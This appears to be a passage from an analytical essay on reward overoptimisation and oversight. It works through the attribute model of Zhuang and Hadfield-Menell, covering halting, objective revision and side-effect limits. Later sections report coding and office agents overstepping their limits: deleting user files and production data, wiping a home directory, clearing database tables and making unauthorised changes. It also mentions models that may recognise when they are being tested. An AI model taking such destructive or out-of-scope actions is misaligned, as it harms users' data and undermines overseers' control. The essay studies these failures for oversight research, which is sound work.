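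A plateau is a poor trigger for automatic halting, though. *EvalStop* (2026) simulated a computing platform that trains many models on human feedback, with some runs overoptimising and others healthy. Its method halts a run when scores on separate evaluations fall. Of the runs it halted, 98% were overoptimising, and it wrongly halted 1.5% of the healthy ones. Two simpler methods, which stopped runs at a fixed point or when the training loss levelled off, either halted far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many bad ones. EvalStop's method still needs to be tested on real training runs.

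Warning measures can also fail if they use the beginning of a run as their baseline. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models for legal reasoning, uses two measures that compare proxy and true reward over time. The first is their correlation over a recent stretch of training. The second, the regret gap, is based on the relation between the two rewards during the first tenth of training and measures later departures from it. If true reward falls steadily from the first step while the proxy rises, that relation becomes the baseline and the regret gap stays at zero. The correlation would be strongly negative in that case and would reveal the problem. The exponential example, in which the agent starts from the best possible state, follows this pattern.

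Some proxies hold up well enough that stopping saves only computing time. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length. The proxy reward and the score from a separate judge, GPT-4o, rose together for most of the run. After step 1,500, the judge's score fell only from 3.6 to 3.5. Because the judge is itself a proxy, this is good evidence against a large visible failure but weaker evidence about anything the judge overlooks.

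A person can also weaken optimisation without stopping it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot controllers that choose among 75 candidate actions, by having them sometimes pick an action with less than the top score. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the benefit was modest. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy. Training is guaranteed to approach a policy that small changes can't improve, but that policy may not be the best overall.

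None of this shows that a given proxy has a good stopping point. Marklund and colleagues count early stopping among the ways to limit an agent's capability, but their Goldilocks' Law establishes only that some proxy, optimised to some degree, improves on the starting point. It gives no way to find that proxy or degree, and a person with a different proxy may have no stopping point better than the start.

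### When halting has a cost

Most of these results come from training, where stopping has almost no downside. The person can save the model at regular steps, notice a decline late, and go back to an earlier version. Nobody depends on the unfinished model yet when a company pauses a training run. Once an agent is deployed, the person can't go back in this way, and halting may not even freeze the state as the attribute model assumes.

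Some of the agent's effects continue after it is halted. If the recommender has spread a false rumour, users will go on sharing it after the designer switches the software off. If well-being keeps falling by 0.01 an hour for a week, the extra loss is about 1.7, more than eight times the limit of 0.2 that hourly reviews placed on a slow agent. In general, if the after-effects move the state at a speed of up to w for a time σ, they can add G·w·σ to the loss. A short reaction time can't reduce this term, so the person has to intervene before the agent starts such a process.

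Halting can also leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is moving a platform's records to a new database and has deleted some old ones before the new system can read their replacements. True utility might be 16 before the move, 10 in the middle and 18 at the end. If a person reviews the move in the middle and halts the agent because utility has fallen, it stays at 10. The person would do better to let the agent finish, or to have it restore the old records before it stops. Database engineers avoid this problem by grouping changes so that either all or none take effect. If an agent works this way, a person can safely halt it between groups. Many other tasks, such as surgery or a negotiation, are harder to divide like this.

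The largest loss from halting may arise because people and systems have come to rely on the agent. Suppose that switching off the recommender lowers the platform's true utility by 5 units, because users and advertisers leave when the personalised feed disappears. In the run from the protocol example, true utility reaches 20 at review 2 and drops to 16 at review 3. If the person can only halt the agent, halting at review 2 leaves 15 and halting at review 3 leaves 11, while letting the agent run to the end leaves 14.1. Halting is therefore better than letting it run at review 2 but worse at review 3, when the person first sees a loss. All three outcomes are below the 16 the platform had before it used the agent.

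The comparison changes if the possible loss has no limit. In the exponential example, with a very low bound on the unmentioned attributes, true utility eventually falls by far more than 5, so halting remains worthwhile however late the person notices. A fixed penalty for halting can justify tolerating a limited loss but not an unlimited one. But an early decline looks much the same whether or not the loss is limited.

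After-effects, unfinished tasks and people's reliance on the agent also narrow the scope of Proposition 3. None of these exist before the agent has done anything, so halting immediately still guarantees a gain of zero. Once the agent is in service, both halting and continuing can lead to losses, and the best guarantee may be negative.

Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent for an electricity grid shows how the fallback that exists at the start can disappear. When the agent first arrives, the utility company can leave it idle and keep the value it gets from running the grid with its current staff and methods. After some years the company may have let those staff go, and an idle agent would then leave nobody to maintain the software. To be able to halt the agent without a large loss, the company would have to keep paying for staff and systems it rarely uses.

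The grid also has its own halts, protective shutdowns that cause most of its outages. The agent loosens their thresholds because its objective counts outages but not the disasters the shutdowns prevent. A manager judged only on outages would have the same reason to delay switching the agent off.

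## When revising the objective guarantees improvement

Proposition 3 depends on an agent that wrecks diversity for a tiny gain in ad revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this agent by assuming efficiency. If the agent is efficient and not too fast, a person who revises the objective often enough can guarantee that true utility rises from each review to the next. The guarantee ends when the state reaches a particular kind of tie between attributes, where true utility may be far below its maximum.

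### The efficient agent

Suppose the agent receives a proxy objective Ũ in state s^(0). A feasible state s is efficiently reachable from s^(0) if no other feasible state s′ meets both of these conditions:

- Ũ(s′) ≥ Ũ(s);
- |s′_i − s_i^(0)| ≤ |s_i − s_i^(0)| for every attribute i, with strict inequality for at least one.

An efficient agent moves only through efficiently reachable states. In other words, it never changes an attribute by more than its score requires.

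The worst-case agent fails this test. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), it raised ad revenue to 1.2 and cut diversity to 2, but the same ad revenue was available with diversity at 6.97. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* describes an agent that "will not purposelessly decrease" unmentioned attributes, but its formal definition is stricter. The definition also stops the agent from raising an unmentioned attribute, because undoing the rise would free some of the shared resource without lowering the score. And while any of the resource is unused, the agent can't leave an unmentioned attribute below its starting value, because it could use the spare resource to restore part of the loss. A recommender with spare room in the interface would have to fill that room before it cut any unmentioned attribute.

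The definition still allows any reduction in an unmentioned attribute that makes possible a gain on the proxy objective, however much the person loses. The whole route from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) is efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't prevent overoptimisation. The agent can also choose which unmentioned attribute to reduce. It may take the entire reduction from diversity or from well-being, even if that attribute is already scarce and the other is plentiful.

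### Theorem 3

At a review, the person works out the sensitivity of every attribute in the current state and names the J most sensitive. The J-th must be strictly more sensitive than the next. The proxy objective is true utility with the unnamed attributes held at their current levels, Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K^(0)), where s_J stands for the named attributes and s_K for the unnamed ones. By Theorem 3, the current state has a neighbourhood in which every efficiently reachable state that scores higher on this objective also has higher true utility.

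At (1, 1, 7, 7), the person would name ad revenue and engagement quality. If the agent then reduces diversity to raise ad revenue to 2, diversity falls only from 7 to 6.78, and U rises from 16 to 16.78.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume here that U is concave, C is convex, and both are smooth. They keep the compactness condition from Theorem 2, which the proof of Theorem 3 doesn't use, so that both results apply to the same world. In that world, a fixed objective can lead to ruin, but a well-chosen one leads to improvement for a while.

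The proof compares a first-order gain with a second-order error. Because the gap in sensitivity is strict, there is a number α and a margin m such that, close to the current state, every named attribute has a sensitivity above α + m and every unmentioned one has a sensitivity below α − m. (The paper calls the margin δ, the same letter as the review interval.)

Efficiency then supplies two facts. The agent leaves no more of the resource unused than it found, since otherwise some attribute must have fallen and the agent could have put part of it back. And no unmentioned attribute has risen. To first order, then, whatever the unmentioned attributes released has gone into the named ones. Each unit of resource moved this way costs the person less than α − m and gains them more than α + m. If X is the resource spent on the named attributes, the change in true utility is at least

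2mX − Kd²,

where d is the largest change in any attribute and K is a constant that covers the curvature of U and C. Halving the size of a move halves the first term but quarters the second, so for small enough moves the gain wins.

The exact form of the objective matters as well as the choice of attributes. If the designer chose the right two attributes but weighted ad revenue ten times as heavily as engagement quality, the agent could raise its score by sacrificing engagement quality for ad revenue, and true utility could fall.

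### A case the proof leaves out

The lower bound replaces each named attribute's sensitivity with the smaller number α + m. This is valid for attributes that have risen, but it understates the loss from any that have fallen, because a higher sensitivity means a bigger loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the proxy objective increases overall, but not that every named attribute does.

A named attribute can fall without harm. Suppose the platform is at (4, 1, 6.44, 6.44), and the named attributes are ad revenue and engagement quality. An efficient agent might cut ad revenue to 3 and use the freed resource to raise engagement quality to 2.83. The other two attributes do not change, so true utility rises by 0.83 along with the proxy objective.

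The opposite trade would be dangerous. Suppose the agent raised ad revenue to 4.6, let engagement quality drop to 0.5 and compensated by lowering diversity to 6.09. The proxy objective would rise by 0.1 while true utility fell by 0.25. Smaller trades of the same kind would also lower true utility, so if an efficient agent could make them, Theorem 3 would be false.

An exchange argument, which is not in the paper, shows that it can't. The agent could have gained the same 0.1 by leaving engagement quality at 1 and raising ad revenue to 4.1, with diversity at 6.38. Every change would have been smaller, so the original state was not efficiently reachable. In general, if a named attribute that fell were more sensitive than one that rose, the agent could undo a little of both changes, keep its score and have resource left over. So in an efficiently reachable state, every named attribute that fell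 is at most as sensitive as every one that rose. Some number β lies between the sensitivities of the two groups, and valuing all the named attributes at β gives a valid lower bound whichever way each one moved. Since β is within the range of the named sensitivities, it is still above α + m.

This leaves one loose end. When the named attributes mostly trade with each other, the net resource X spent on them can be close to zero, and then 2mX may no longer outweigh the error term. Concavity and convexity remove the error term altogether. If all derivatives are taken at the final state s instead of the starting state (those of the proxy objective for the named attributes), the same steps give

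U(s) − U(s^(0)) ≥ (β − γ)F,

where γ is the highest sensitivity among the unmentioned attributes and F is the resource they released, priced at the final state. If they released any, true utility has risen. If they released none, they haven't changed, and true utility has risen by exactly as much as the proxy objective. So Theorem 3 stands, and improvement extends at least as far as the named attributes remain the more sensitive ones.

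### How often the person must review

Theorem 3 covers only a neighbourhood of the current state, and an agent that keeps the same objective will eventually leave that neighbourhood. Proposition 4 extends the guarantee through repeated reviews. At each review, the person names the J most sensitive attributes again and gives the agent a new objective, which is true utility with the other attributes held at their new levels. The printed formula mistakenly holds the named attributes instead. If reviews are δ apart and the agent's speed is at most v, it moves at most v·δ before the next review. True utility is therefore sure to rise until then if every point within v·δ of the current state lies inside the neighbourhood.

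Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't calculate the size of the neighbourhood for their recommender, but the example is simple enough that we can. If the resource is fully used, with the two named attributes at a and the two unmentioned ones at a higher level b, the closest efficiently reachable state that is no better for the person is one where a named and an unmentioned attribute have swapped levels. From (1, 1, 7, 7), for instance, the agent can reach (7, 1, 1, 7), where U is 16 again. The distance between these states is √(6² + 6²), or 8.49, and the general formula is √2·(b − a). Dividing the distance by the speed gives the longest safe review interval.

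| State at the review | True utility | Radius | Longest safe interval at v = 0.1 an hour | Longest safe interval at v = 10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16.0 | 8.49 | 85 hours | 51 minutes |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 18.8 | 4.81 | 48 hours | 29 minutes |
| (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) | 19.7 | 2.59 | 26 hours | 16 minutes |
| (4.5, 4.5, 5.45, 5.45) | 19.9 | 1.35 | 13 hours | 8 minutes |
| (4.9, 4.9, 5.10, 5.10) | 20.0 | 0.28 | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |

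Reviews have to become more frequent as the state nears balance, because the gap in sensitivity shrinks and a smaller movement can reverse it. A review schedule that was safe when the agent was new can therefore become unsafe just when the results look best, even though neither the agent nor the person has changed.

Any delay before a revision takes effect counts towards the interval. Someone supervising the fast agent at (4.5, 4.5, 5.45, 5.45) has only eight minutes, so the ten-minute reaction time from the halting example would be too long. Hourly reviews of that agent are too infrequent even at the start, because in an hour it can go past (7, 1, 1, 7) to about (7.07, 1, 0.10, 7), where U is 15.2.

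The slow agent is much easier to supervise. At 0.1 an hour with daily reviews, v·δ is 2.4, and the guarantee lasts until the two pairs of attributes are about 1.7 apart, at (4.08, 4.08, 5.78, 5.78). Halting the agent there gives a true utility of 19.71, only 0.29 below the maximum. When the attributes stay in equal pairs, this shortfall is roughly (v·δ)²/20. Reviewing twice as often cuts it to a quarter, so in this example recovering the last few hundredths hardly justifies the extra reviews.

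Theorem 3 compares true utility only with its level at the last review. Between reviews, true utility can peak and start to fall. On the way from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (7, 1, 1, 7), it rises to 18 at (5, 1, 5, 7) and then falls back to its starting level. The peak is only 4.47 from the start, so the person would have to review the slow agent about every 45 hours, instead of every 85, to catch it before it passes the peak.

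Proposition 4's proof treats each review as a fresh start, so the agent must measure efficiency from the state at the latest review. Under the protocol, however, an agent that receives the same objective twice keeps its old plan, which may be efficient only relative to an earlier state. Suppose the agent starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and by the first review has drawn equally on diversity and well-being to reach (4, 1, 6.44, 6.44). It could then raise ad revenue to 4.01, restore well-being to 7 and cut diversity to 5.82. This is efficient relative to the original state but wasteful relative to the state at the review. U falls from 17.88 to 17.83, even though the agent has moved only 0.83 since the review, well within the radius.

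Treating every objective as new avoids this problem but removes the protocol's safeguard against an agent whose gains shrink from one review to the next. Theorem 3 guarantees that each step increases utility but sets no minimum for the increase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their results don't bound the amount of utility the agent generates.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper read Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 as roughly a form of gradient descent, a method that improves a function through many small steps, each in the locally best direction. Here each step would use only the few largest components of that direction. The comparison explains why the steps must be small, but it makes the agent sound more predictable than it is. An efficient agent may take any efficient route, including one that draws on the scarcest of the unmentioned attributes. Another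 reviewer objected that the submitted version claimed a scenario where interaction is necessary, while the results show that revision is sufficient for improvement under strong assumptions; the published abstract calls interaction "desirable".

### Where the guarantee ends

Theorem 3 requires a strict gap between the J-th most sensitive attribute and the next. If the top J + 1 are tied, the person can't name them all, and whichever one they leave out is as valuable at the margin as those they name.

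The recommender can get into this position through a series of successful revisions. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 3, 9.43), where U is 14.43, and the objective can include only two attributes. The designer chooses ad revenue and engagement quality, and the agent raises both by reducing well-being, which is plentiful. At (3, 3, 3, 8.54), U has risen to 17.54. Ad revenue, engagement quality and diversity now each have a sensitivity of 0.167, compared with 0.059 for well-being.

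If the designer sends the same objective again, the agent may continue to draw on well-being. That would raise ad revenue and engagement quality to 3.39, lower well-being to 8.25 and lift U to 18.03. But the agent may equally draw on diversity and go to (3.39, 3.39, 2, 8.54), where U is 17.33. Both moves are efficient and earn the same score. Smaller moves don't help, because any shift of resource that makes the three tied attributes unequal lowers their sum.

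No other choice of two attributes restores the guarantee. Naming diversity instead of engagement quality leaves the agent free to reduce engagement quality. Naming well-being and one of the tied attributes lets the agent reduce a scarce attribute to increase a plentiful one. A cautious designer would halt the agent at a true utility of 17.54, although 20 is attainable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine revision with a limit on side effects to get past this point.

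A longer objective would also have helped here. If it had room for three attributes, the designer could name all the tied ones and leave only well-being for the agent to draw on. The guarantee would then continue until all four attributes were equal at (5, 5, 5, 5). More generally, if the objective can name every attribute but one, the guarantee ends only when all the attributes are tied, and under the paper's assumptions that state is the best possible once the resource is fully used. The stall is therefore a problem for objectives that leave out two or more attributes. If people care about many attributes and the objective is short, ties at the top could come early.

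*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a different kind of guarantee with a similar gap. It keeps a single proxy reward and adds a regularisation term that penalises the agent for departing from its original policy. The gain in true reward is at least the proxy reward minus this term, so an agent that raises the difference above zero must have improved true reward. But in some problems, no policy raises the difference above zero even though some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward. This can happen when the improvement requires an action in a state where the original policy never took it. The safeguard still prevents the proxy from doing harm, but it can't certify the available improvement. The person in the attribute model is in much the same position at (3, 3, 3, 8.54).

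### Whether trained agents are efficient

Efficiency is a demanding condition because the agent must achieve its score in the least disruptive way, counting changes to attributes its objective omits. If the objective covers only ad revenue and engagement quality, it gives the agent no reason to use spare resource to restore diversity. Competition for the resource partly makes up for this, since an agent that needs everything it frees will leave little idle. Nothing is left over by the end of complete optimisation, but before then the agent may waste whatever it doesn't yet need.

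Coding agents offer some evidence because they often work among files that their instructions don't mention. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can complete a task without overwriting the user's changes and data. This is close to a test of efficiency for one unmentioned attribute. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, scored slightly below its predecessor GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites alone and matched it on completing the task while avoiding them. In separate coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though at low absolute rates.

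An agent can go beyond the user's intent and still be efficient. If it deletes someone's old backups because it needs the disk space, it harms an attribute its objective doesn't mention, but the definition of efficiency permits this because the harm serves the objective. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the system card warned that the model could become too persistent and treat actions as permitted unless explicitly prohibited. This resembles the efficient agent in the theoretical model, which treats whatever its objective omits as available.

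Other losses served no objective. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files "in a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach). It wiped the home directory while trying to overwrite a variable that holds a directory's location. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and extremely rare. eWeek describes an investor, Matt Shumer, who lost almost all the files on his Mac, and a case in which GPT-5.6 mistakenly ran destructive tests that cleared database tables. These accidents are inefficient in the model's sense, since the agent could have achieved at least as much without deleting the data.

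Newer models waste less, by their developers' measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests, including actions that lose data. Astra also received about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These flags don't show how efficient Astra is, because misaligned behaviour includes more than waste. OpenAI adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found reckless and destructive actions substantially reduced in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7, but its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5 still found them sometimes.

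So trained agents are probably close to efficient on most tasks and occasionally very far from it. Theorem 3 requires them never to be.

### When the agent is only roughly efficient

Part of the guarantee survives a moderate amount of waste. The following bound is not in the paper, but it comes from the same first-order comparison. Suppose that for every unit of resource the agent puts into the named attributes, it destroys another w units taken from the unmentioned ones. Let σ_J be the lowest sensitivity among the named attributes and σ_K the highest among the unmentioned. If the named attributes don't fall, each unit put into them gains at least σ_J and costs at most (1 + w)σ_K. For small moves, true utility still rises if

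w < σ_J/σ_K − 1.

At (1, 1, 7, 7) the ratio of sensitivities is 7, so the agent can waste almost six units for every unit it uses and the person is still better off. The worst-case agent at the beginning of this section wasted about a hundred units for every unit it used. At (4.5, 4.5, 5.45, 5.45) the ratio is only 1.21, so the tolerance drops to about a fifth of a unit, and at a tie it is zero. A person who suspects some waste should therefore stop revising earlier than Proposition 4 implies and accept a less balanced state.

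Someone who can see every attribute can detect steady waste of this kind. If the shared resource was fully used at one review, an efficient agent will leave it fully used at the next. Spare capacity at the second review is a sign that the agent has destroyed something unnecessarily, even if true utility has gone up.

Rare accidents are harder to deal with because a single one can wipe out the gains from many intervals of careful work. When they are possible, the person can at best expect improvement on average. In the earlier protocol example, true utility rose by 2.8 in the first interval and by 1.2 in the second. If each interval also had a one-in-five chance of an accident that reduced utility by 8 units, the expected loss per interval would be 1.6. Running the agent would then be worth the risk in the first interval but not in the second.

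The review interval also needs more care than the table suggests. Eighty-five hours is safe at the start for an efficient agent with a speed of 0.1 an hour, but in that time a wasteful agent of the same speed could lower both diversity and well-being from 7 almost to 1, reducing U from 16 to about 4. The bound derived for halting still holds when the agent is inefficient. If the person reviews this agent daily and reacts without delay, the bound limits the damage between reviews to 4.8. Someone who can't rule out waste should base the interval on how much loss from waste they could accept, which will often mean reviewing much sooner than Proposition 4 requires.

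## Revision combined with limits on side effects

At (3, 3, 3, 8.54), a cautious person had to halt the agent because it could reduce a scarce attribute that the objective had no room to include. A side-effect limit removes that danger by requiring the agent to leave every attribute outside the objective at its current level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this limit on its own, then combine it with revision, which lets the person reach the best attainable state.

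### The limit on its own

The proxy objective in Proposition 2, like the one in Theorem 3, computes utility as if the unmentioned attributes stayed at their starting levels. If the agent does leave them there, the proxy equals true utility, as a single substitution shows. This holds for any choice of mentioned attributes and however far the agent moves, so overoptimisation can't happen even if nobody reviews the agent.

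The agent may also achieve nothing. Suppose the state is (1, 1, 7, 7) and the designer, following Theorem 3, names ad revenue and engagement quality. Diversity and well-being, frozen at 7, take up 98 of the 100 units of resource. That leaves 2 units for the named attributes, and (1, 1) is already the best use of them. If the designer instead names ad revenue and diversity, the agent can bring both to 5, which raises U from 16 to 18. It then stops until the designer names another pair.

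The limit protects only against omissions from the objective. If the designer names ad revenue and diversity but gives ad revenue ten times the weight, the agent ends at (7.04, 1, 0.70, 7), where U is 15.7.

### Reaching the best state

Under Proposition 5, the person names the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one at each review, breaking ties however they like, and the agent leaves all the others unchanged. Utility then converges to the highest value that any feasible state allows. From the stalled state, where U is 17.54, this takes three revisions.

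| Revision | Attributes named | State the agent reaches | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ad revenue, well-being | (6.40, 3, 3, 6.40) | 18.81 |
| 2 | engagement quality, well-being | (6.40, 5, 3, 5) | 19.40 |
| 3 | diversity, ad revenue | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.00 |

The three-way tie that blocked progress before is now harmless, because the agent can't touch the tied attributes that the person leaves out.

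Late reviews also do no harm beyond lost time, because an agent that finishes its trade before the review has nothing left to gain and stays where it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the combined method needs the assumptions of both the side-effect limit and the efficient agent, but their proof uses neither efficiency nor a speed limit.

To see why the end point is optimal, let s* be a state where the resource is fully used and every attribute has the same sensitivity α. Let s′ be any other feasible state, and take all derivatives at s*. Because C is convex,

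0 ≥ C(s′) − C(s*) ≥ Σ (s′_i − s*_i) ∂C/∂s_i.

Because U is concave,

U(s′) − U(s*) ≤ Σ (s′_i − s*_i) ∂U/∂s_i = α Σ (s′_i − s*_i) ∂C/∂s_i ≤ 0.

In words, a unit of resource adds the same utility wherever the person uses it, so no reallocation increases utility. This version is from *Avoiding the Midas Touch*. The main paper swaps ∂U and ∂C in two places and ends with a strict inequality, which would rule out several states being equally good, though the proposition allows this.

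### Gaps in the convergence proof

The proof that the process reaches such a state is weaker. Utility rises from review to review and can't exceed its maximum, so it must converge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that a state with the limiting utility must have equal sensitivities, since otherwise one more revision would push utility above the limit.

This assumes that the gains don't fade too early. Suppose the agent raises U by 0.5 in the first interval, and each later gain is half the previous one. Starting from 17.54, U approaches 18.54, well short of 20, although a worthwhile trade is always available. The protocol permits this because it only requires the agent to approach the best value eventually, and the person may change the objective before then. A tie makes such changes likely. Once ad revenue has risen from 3 to 3.01, it is no longer among the most sensitive attributes, and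 the person moves on to engagement quality.

The person could fix this by keeping each pair until the agent has delivered at least half the gain that the pair offers, though the paper doesn't propose this. The unmentioned attributes don't change in the meantime, so the objective remains the same function. The protocol then keeps the agent on its existing plan, which must approach the pair's best value. The delivered gains can then dwindle only if the available gains do.

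Lower bounds cause a separate problem. Suppose the platform is at (1, 5, 5, 7) and well-being can't go below 7. Proposition 5 pairs ad revenue with well-being, which can't be lowered, so U stays at 18. The person should skip well-being and pair ad revenue with engagement quality or diversity. Continuing in this way leads to (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7), where U is 19.37. This is the best attainable state, yet well-being is still less sensitive than the rest, contrary to the proof's claim that all sensitivities must be equal. The optimality argument still holds with a small change. An attribute at its lower bound can only go up, and using resource to raise it increases U less than using that resource elsewhere.

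### The link to coordinate optimisation

The same procedure exists in numerical optimisation. *Analyzing and Improving Greedy 2-Coordinate Updates for Equality-Constrained Optimization via Steepest Descent* (Ramesh, Mishkin and colleagues, 2023) studies functions whose n variables must add up to a fixed total. Each step raises one variable and lowers another by the same amount, and the greedy rule picks the two with the largest and smallest partial derivatives.

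The recommender fits this description if we measure each attribute by the resource it uses, x_i = s_i². The x_i then sum to 100, and the derivative of U with respect to x_i is the attribute's sensitivity. The same change of variables works whenever C is a sum of separate terms, one per attribute.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that each step under the greedy rule multiplies the shortfall from the best value by at most 1 − 2μ₁/L₂. Here L₂ limits how fast the derivatives can change, and μ₁ measures how strongly the function pulls towards its optimum. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, although μ₁ can be smaller when there are more of them. For the recommender at the stalled state, I calculate that each revision is guaranteed to remove only about 2% of the remaining shortfall. The actual revisions removed about half of it, then half of what was left, then the rest.

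Choosing pairs at random also works, but the guaranteed number of steps is between 2n and 2n² times as large. Ranking the attributes by sensitivity therefore affects speed, not safety. Under a strict side-effect limit, someone who can't rank the attributes could name random pairs and still make progress, as long as they correctly weigh the two attributes in each pair against each other.

Ramesh and colleagues also show that skipping variables at their bounds isn't enough. A variable just above its bound can release only a tiny amount, and there may be many such wasted steps in a row. One remedy is to choose the pair that allows the largest move within the bounds, which takes little computation when there are only lower bounds, as in the attribute model. Another is to push the blocked variable to its bound and continue with the next one in the same step. This keeps the faster rate, but the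 objective would sometimes need room for more than two attributes.

### Protecting what nobody has listed

All of this depends on the agent leaving alone things nobody has named to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when the attributes form "a presumably large and unknown set". *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) comes close to Proposition 2's premise by training agents to control chosen variables and penalising any change in the others. But its designers can give the agent a full list of variables, which the person in the attribute model can't.

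Other penalties try to do without the list. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe two of them. Relative reachability penalises actions that make states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. For an action a and a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing, the penalty is

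Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|,

where Q_i is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking that action. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty, after dividing the penalty by a scale such as the total the agent could achieve after a₀. The hope is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals probably affects the person's real ones too.

In the example of the box-carrying robot with the vase in its path, again with invented numbers, the robot gets a reward of 1 for the box, and a detour reduces its reward by 0.2. It has two auxiliary goals, stacking the room's objects in a corner and reaching the far door, each worth 10 if it does nothing now. Breaking the vase lowers the value of the stacking goal to 6, so the scaled penalty is 4/20, or 0.2. The robot takes the detour only if λ is above 1. If neither auxiliary goal depended on the vase,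 no value of λ would make the robot take the detour.

The penalty only discourages side effects, whereas Proposition 2 requires prohibiting them. A penalty can do better than a prohibition if it is the right size. Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and is penalised by λ for each unit of change in diversity or well-being. If λ is 7 or more, it stays where it is. At λ = 1 it moves to (5, 5, 5, 5) and stops, because a unit of either attribute is worth 1 to the designer. At λ = 0.5 it overshoots to (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16), where U is 19.0, and it would move to the same point from the best state. Choosing λ well therefore requires much of the knowledge that the penalty was supposed to replace.

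Overman and Bayati note that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version adjusts λ after each observed violation, so that the average violation rate settles at or below a chosen target. This is useful for oversight, but it does not achieve the exact freeze in Proposition 2 unless the violation rate is zero.

The penalty also depends on the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) explains that comparing the world with its starting state penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. If an election divides the platform's users, a recommender judged this way has a reason to interfere. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this. Another variant compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoids penalising the agent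 repeatedly for one action. The first problem doesn't arise in the attribute model, because only the agent changes anything.

An agent can also learn which changes are irreversible from the order in which observations occur, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. For example, vases go from whole to broken but never back. But a filter that blocks irreversible changes would still let the recommender reduce diversity from 7 to 1, because in the model it can rebuild diversity later.

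Too much weight on avoiding harm can stop an agent from completing its task. In experiments reported in *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty but no reward for finishing the task reduced success to zero in every run.

### How well current agents respect the limit

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave language-model coding agents harmless tasks and recorded actions the user had not authorised. In one scenario, an agent asked to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials.

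The study also compared prompts that stated the permitted scope with otherwise identical prompts that didn't. In 76 hand-picked scenarios run in Claude Code, removing the statement raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when other features of the scenarios varied at random, so its usual size is uncertain. Still, agents kept to the limit better when it was written down, and under the attribute model a person can't write it down completely.

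The software around the model made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. (The OpenHands figure leaves out runs that timed out.)

Office work shows a similar pattern. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user hadn't authorised. Many of these violations involved ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change made before asking the user as a violation. On unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm the unauthorised changes did.

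Violations were about twice as common when records depended on each other or spanned several tools. The comparison isn't causal, but it suggests a difficulty that the attribute model leaves out. In the model, the agent can change any two attributes without affecting the rest. But moving a meeting in a real calendar may notify people outside the company, so a strict freeze could forbid the move.

In a smaller test with three models, *Task Success Is Not Enough* found that a policy of asking for confirmation first cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% but lowered the share of completed goals by 13–17 percentage points. Users may miss the remaining violations because, as *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) points out, a finished task can reassure them that nothing else went wrong.

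Occasional violations of the limits affect the decision to stop in the same way as a nearly efficient agent's rare accidents. If each of the last revisions would gain only a few hundredths, the person may do better to halt the agent before it reaches the best state.

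## What the person must know and be able to see

The revision scheme limits what the person can tell the agent, but it assumes that the person can see every attribute and knows their own utility function. The results on revision depend on both assumptions, and either can fail in a real system.

### Naming the wrong attributes

To choose an objective, the person has to know each attribute's sensitivity, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe informally as how much the person cares about the attribute in the current state. The person can easily forget that sensitivity depends on the current state. When a platform is at (1, 1, 7, 7), in the usual order of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, the last two need more resource least. A designer who asks what matters most about the platform might well still name those two, because losing them would be worst.

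If the designer names those two attributes anyway, the agent takes resources from ad revenue and engagement quality. It ends at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07). The named attributes gain 0.14 in total while the other two lose 2, so true utility falls from 16 to 14.1. Every state along the way is efficient, so assuming that the agent is efficient does not prevent this loss.

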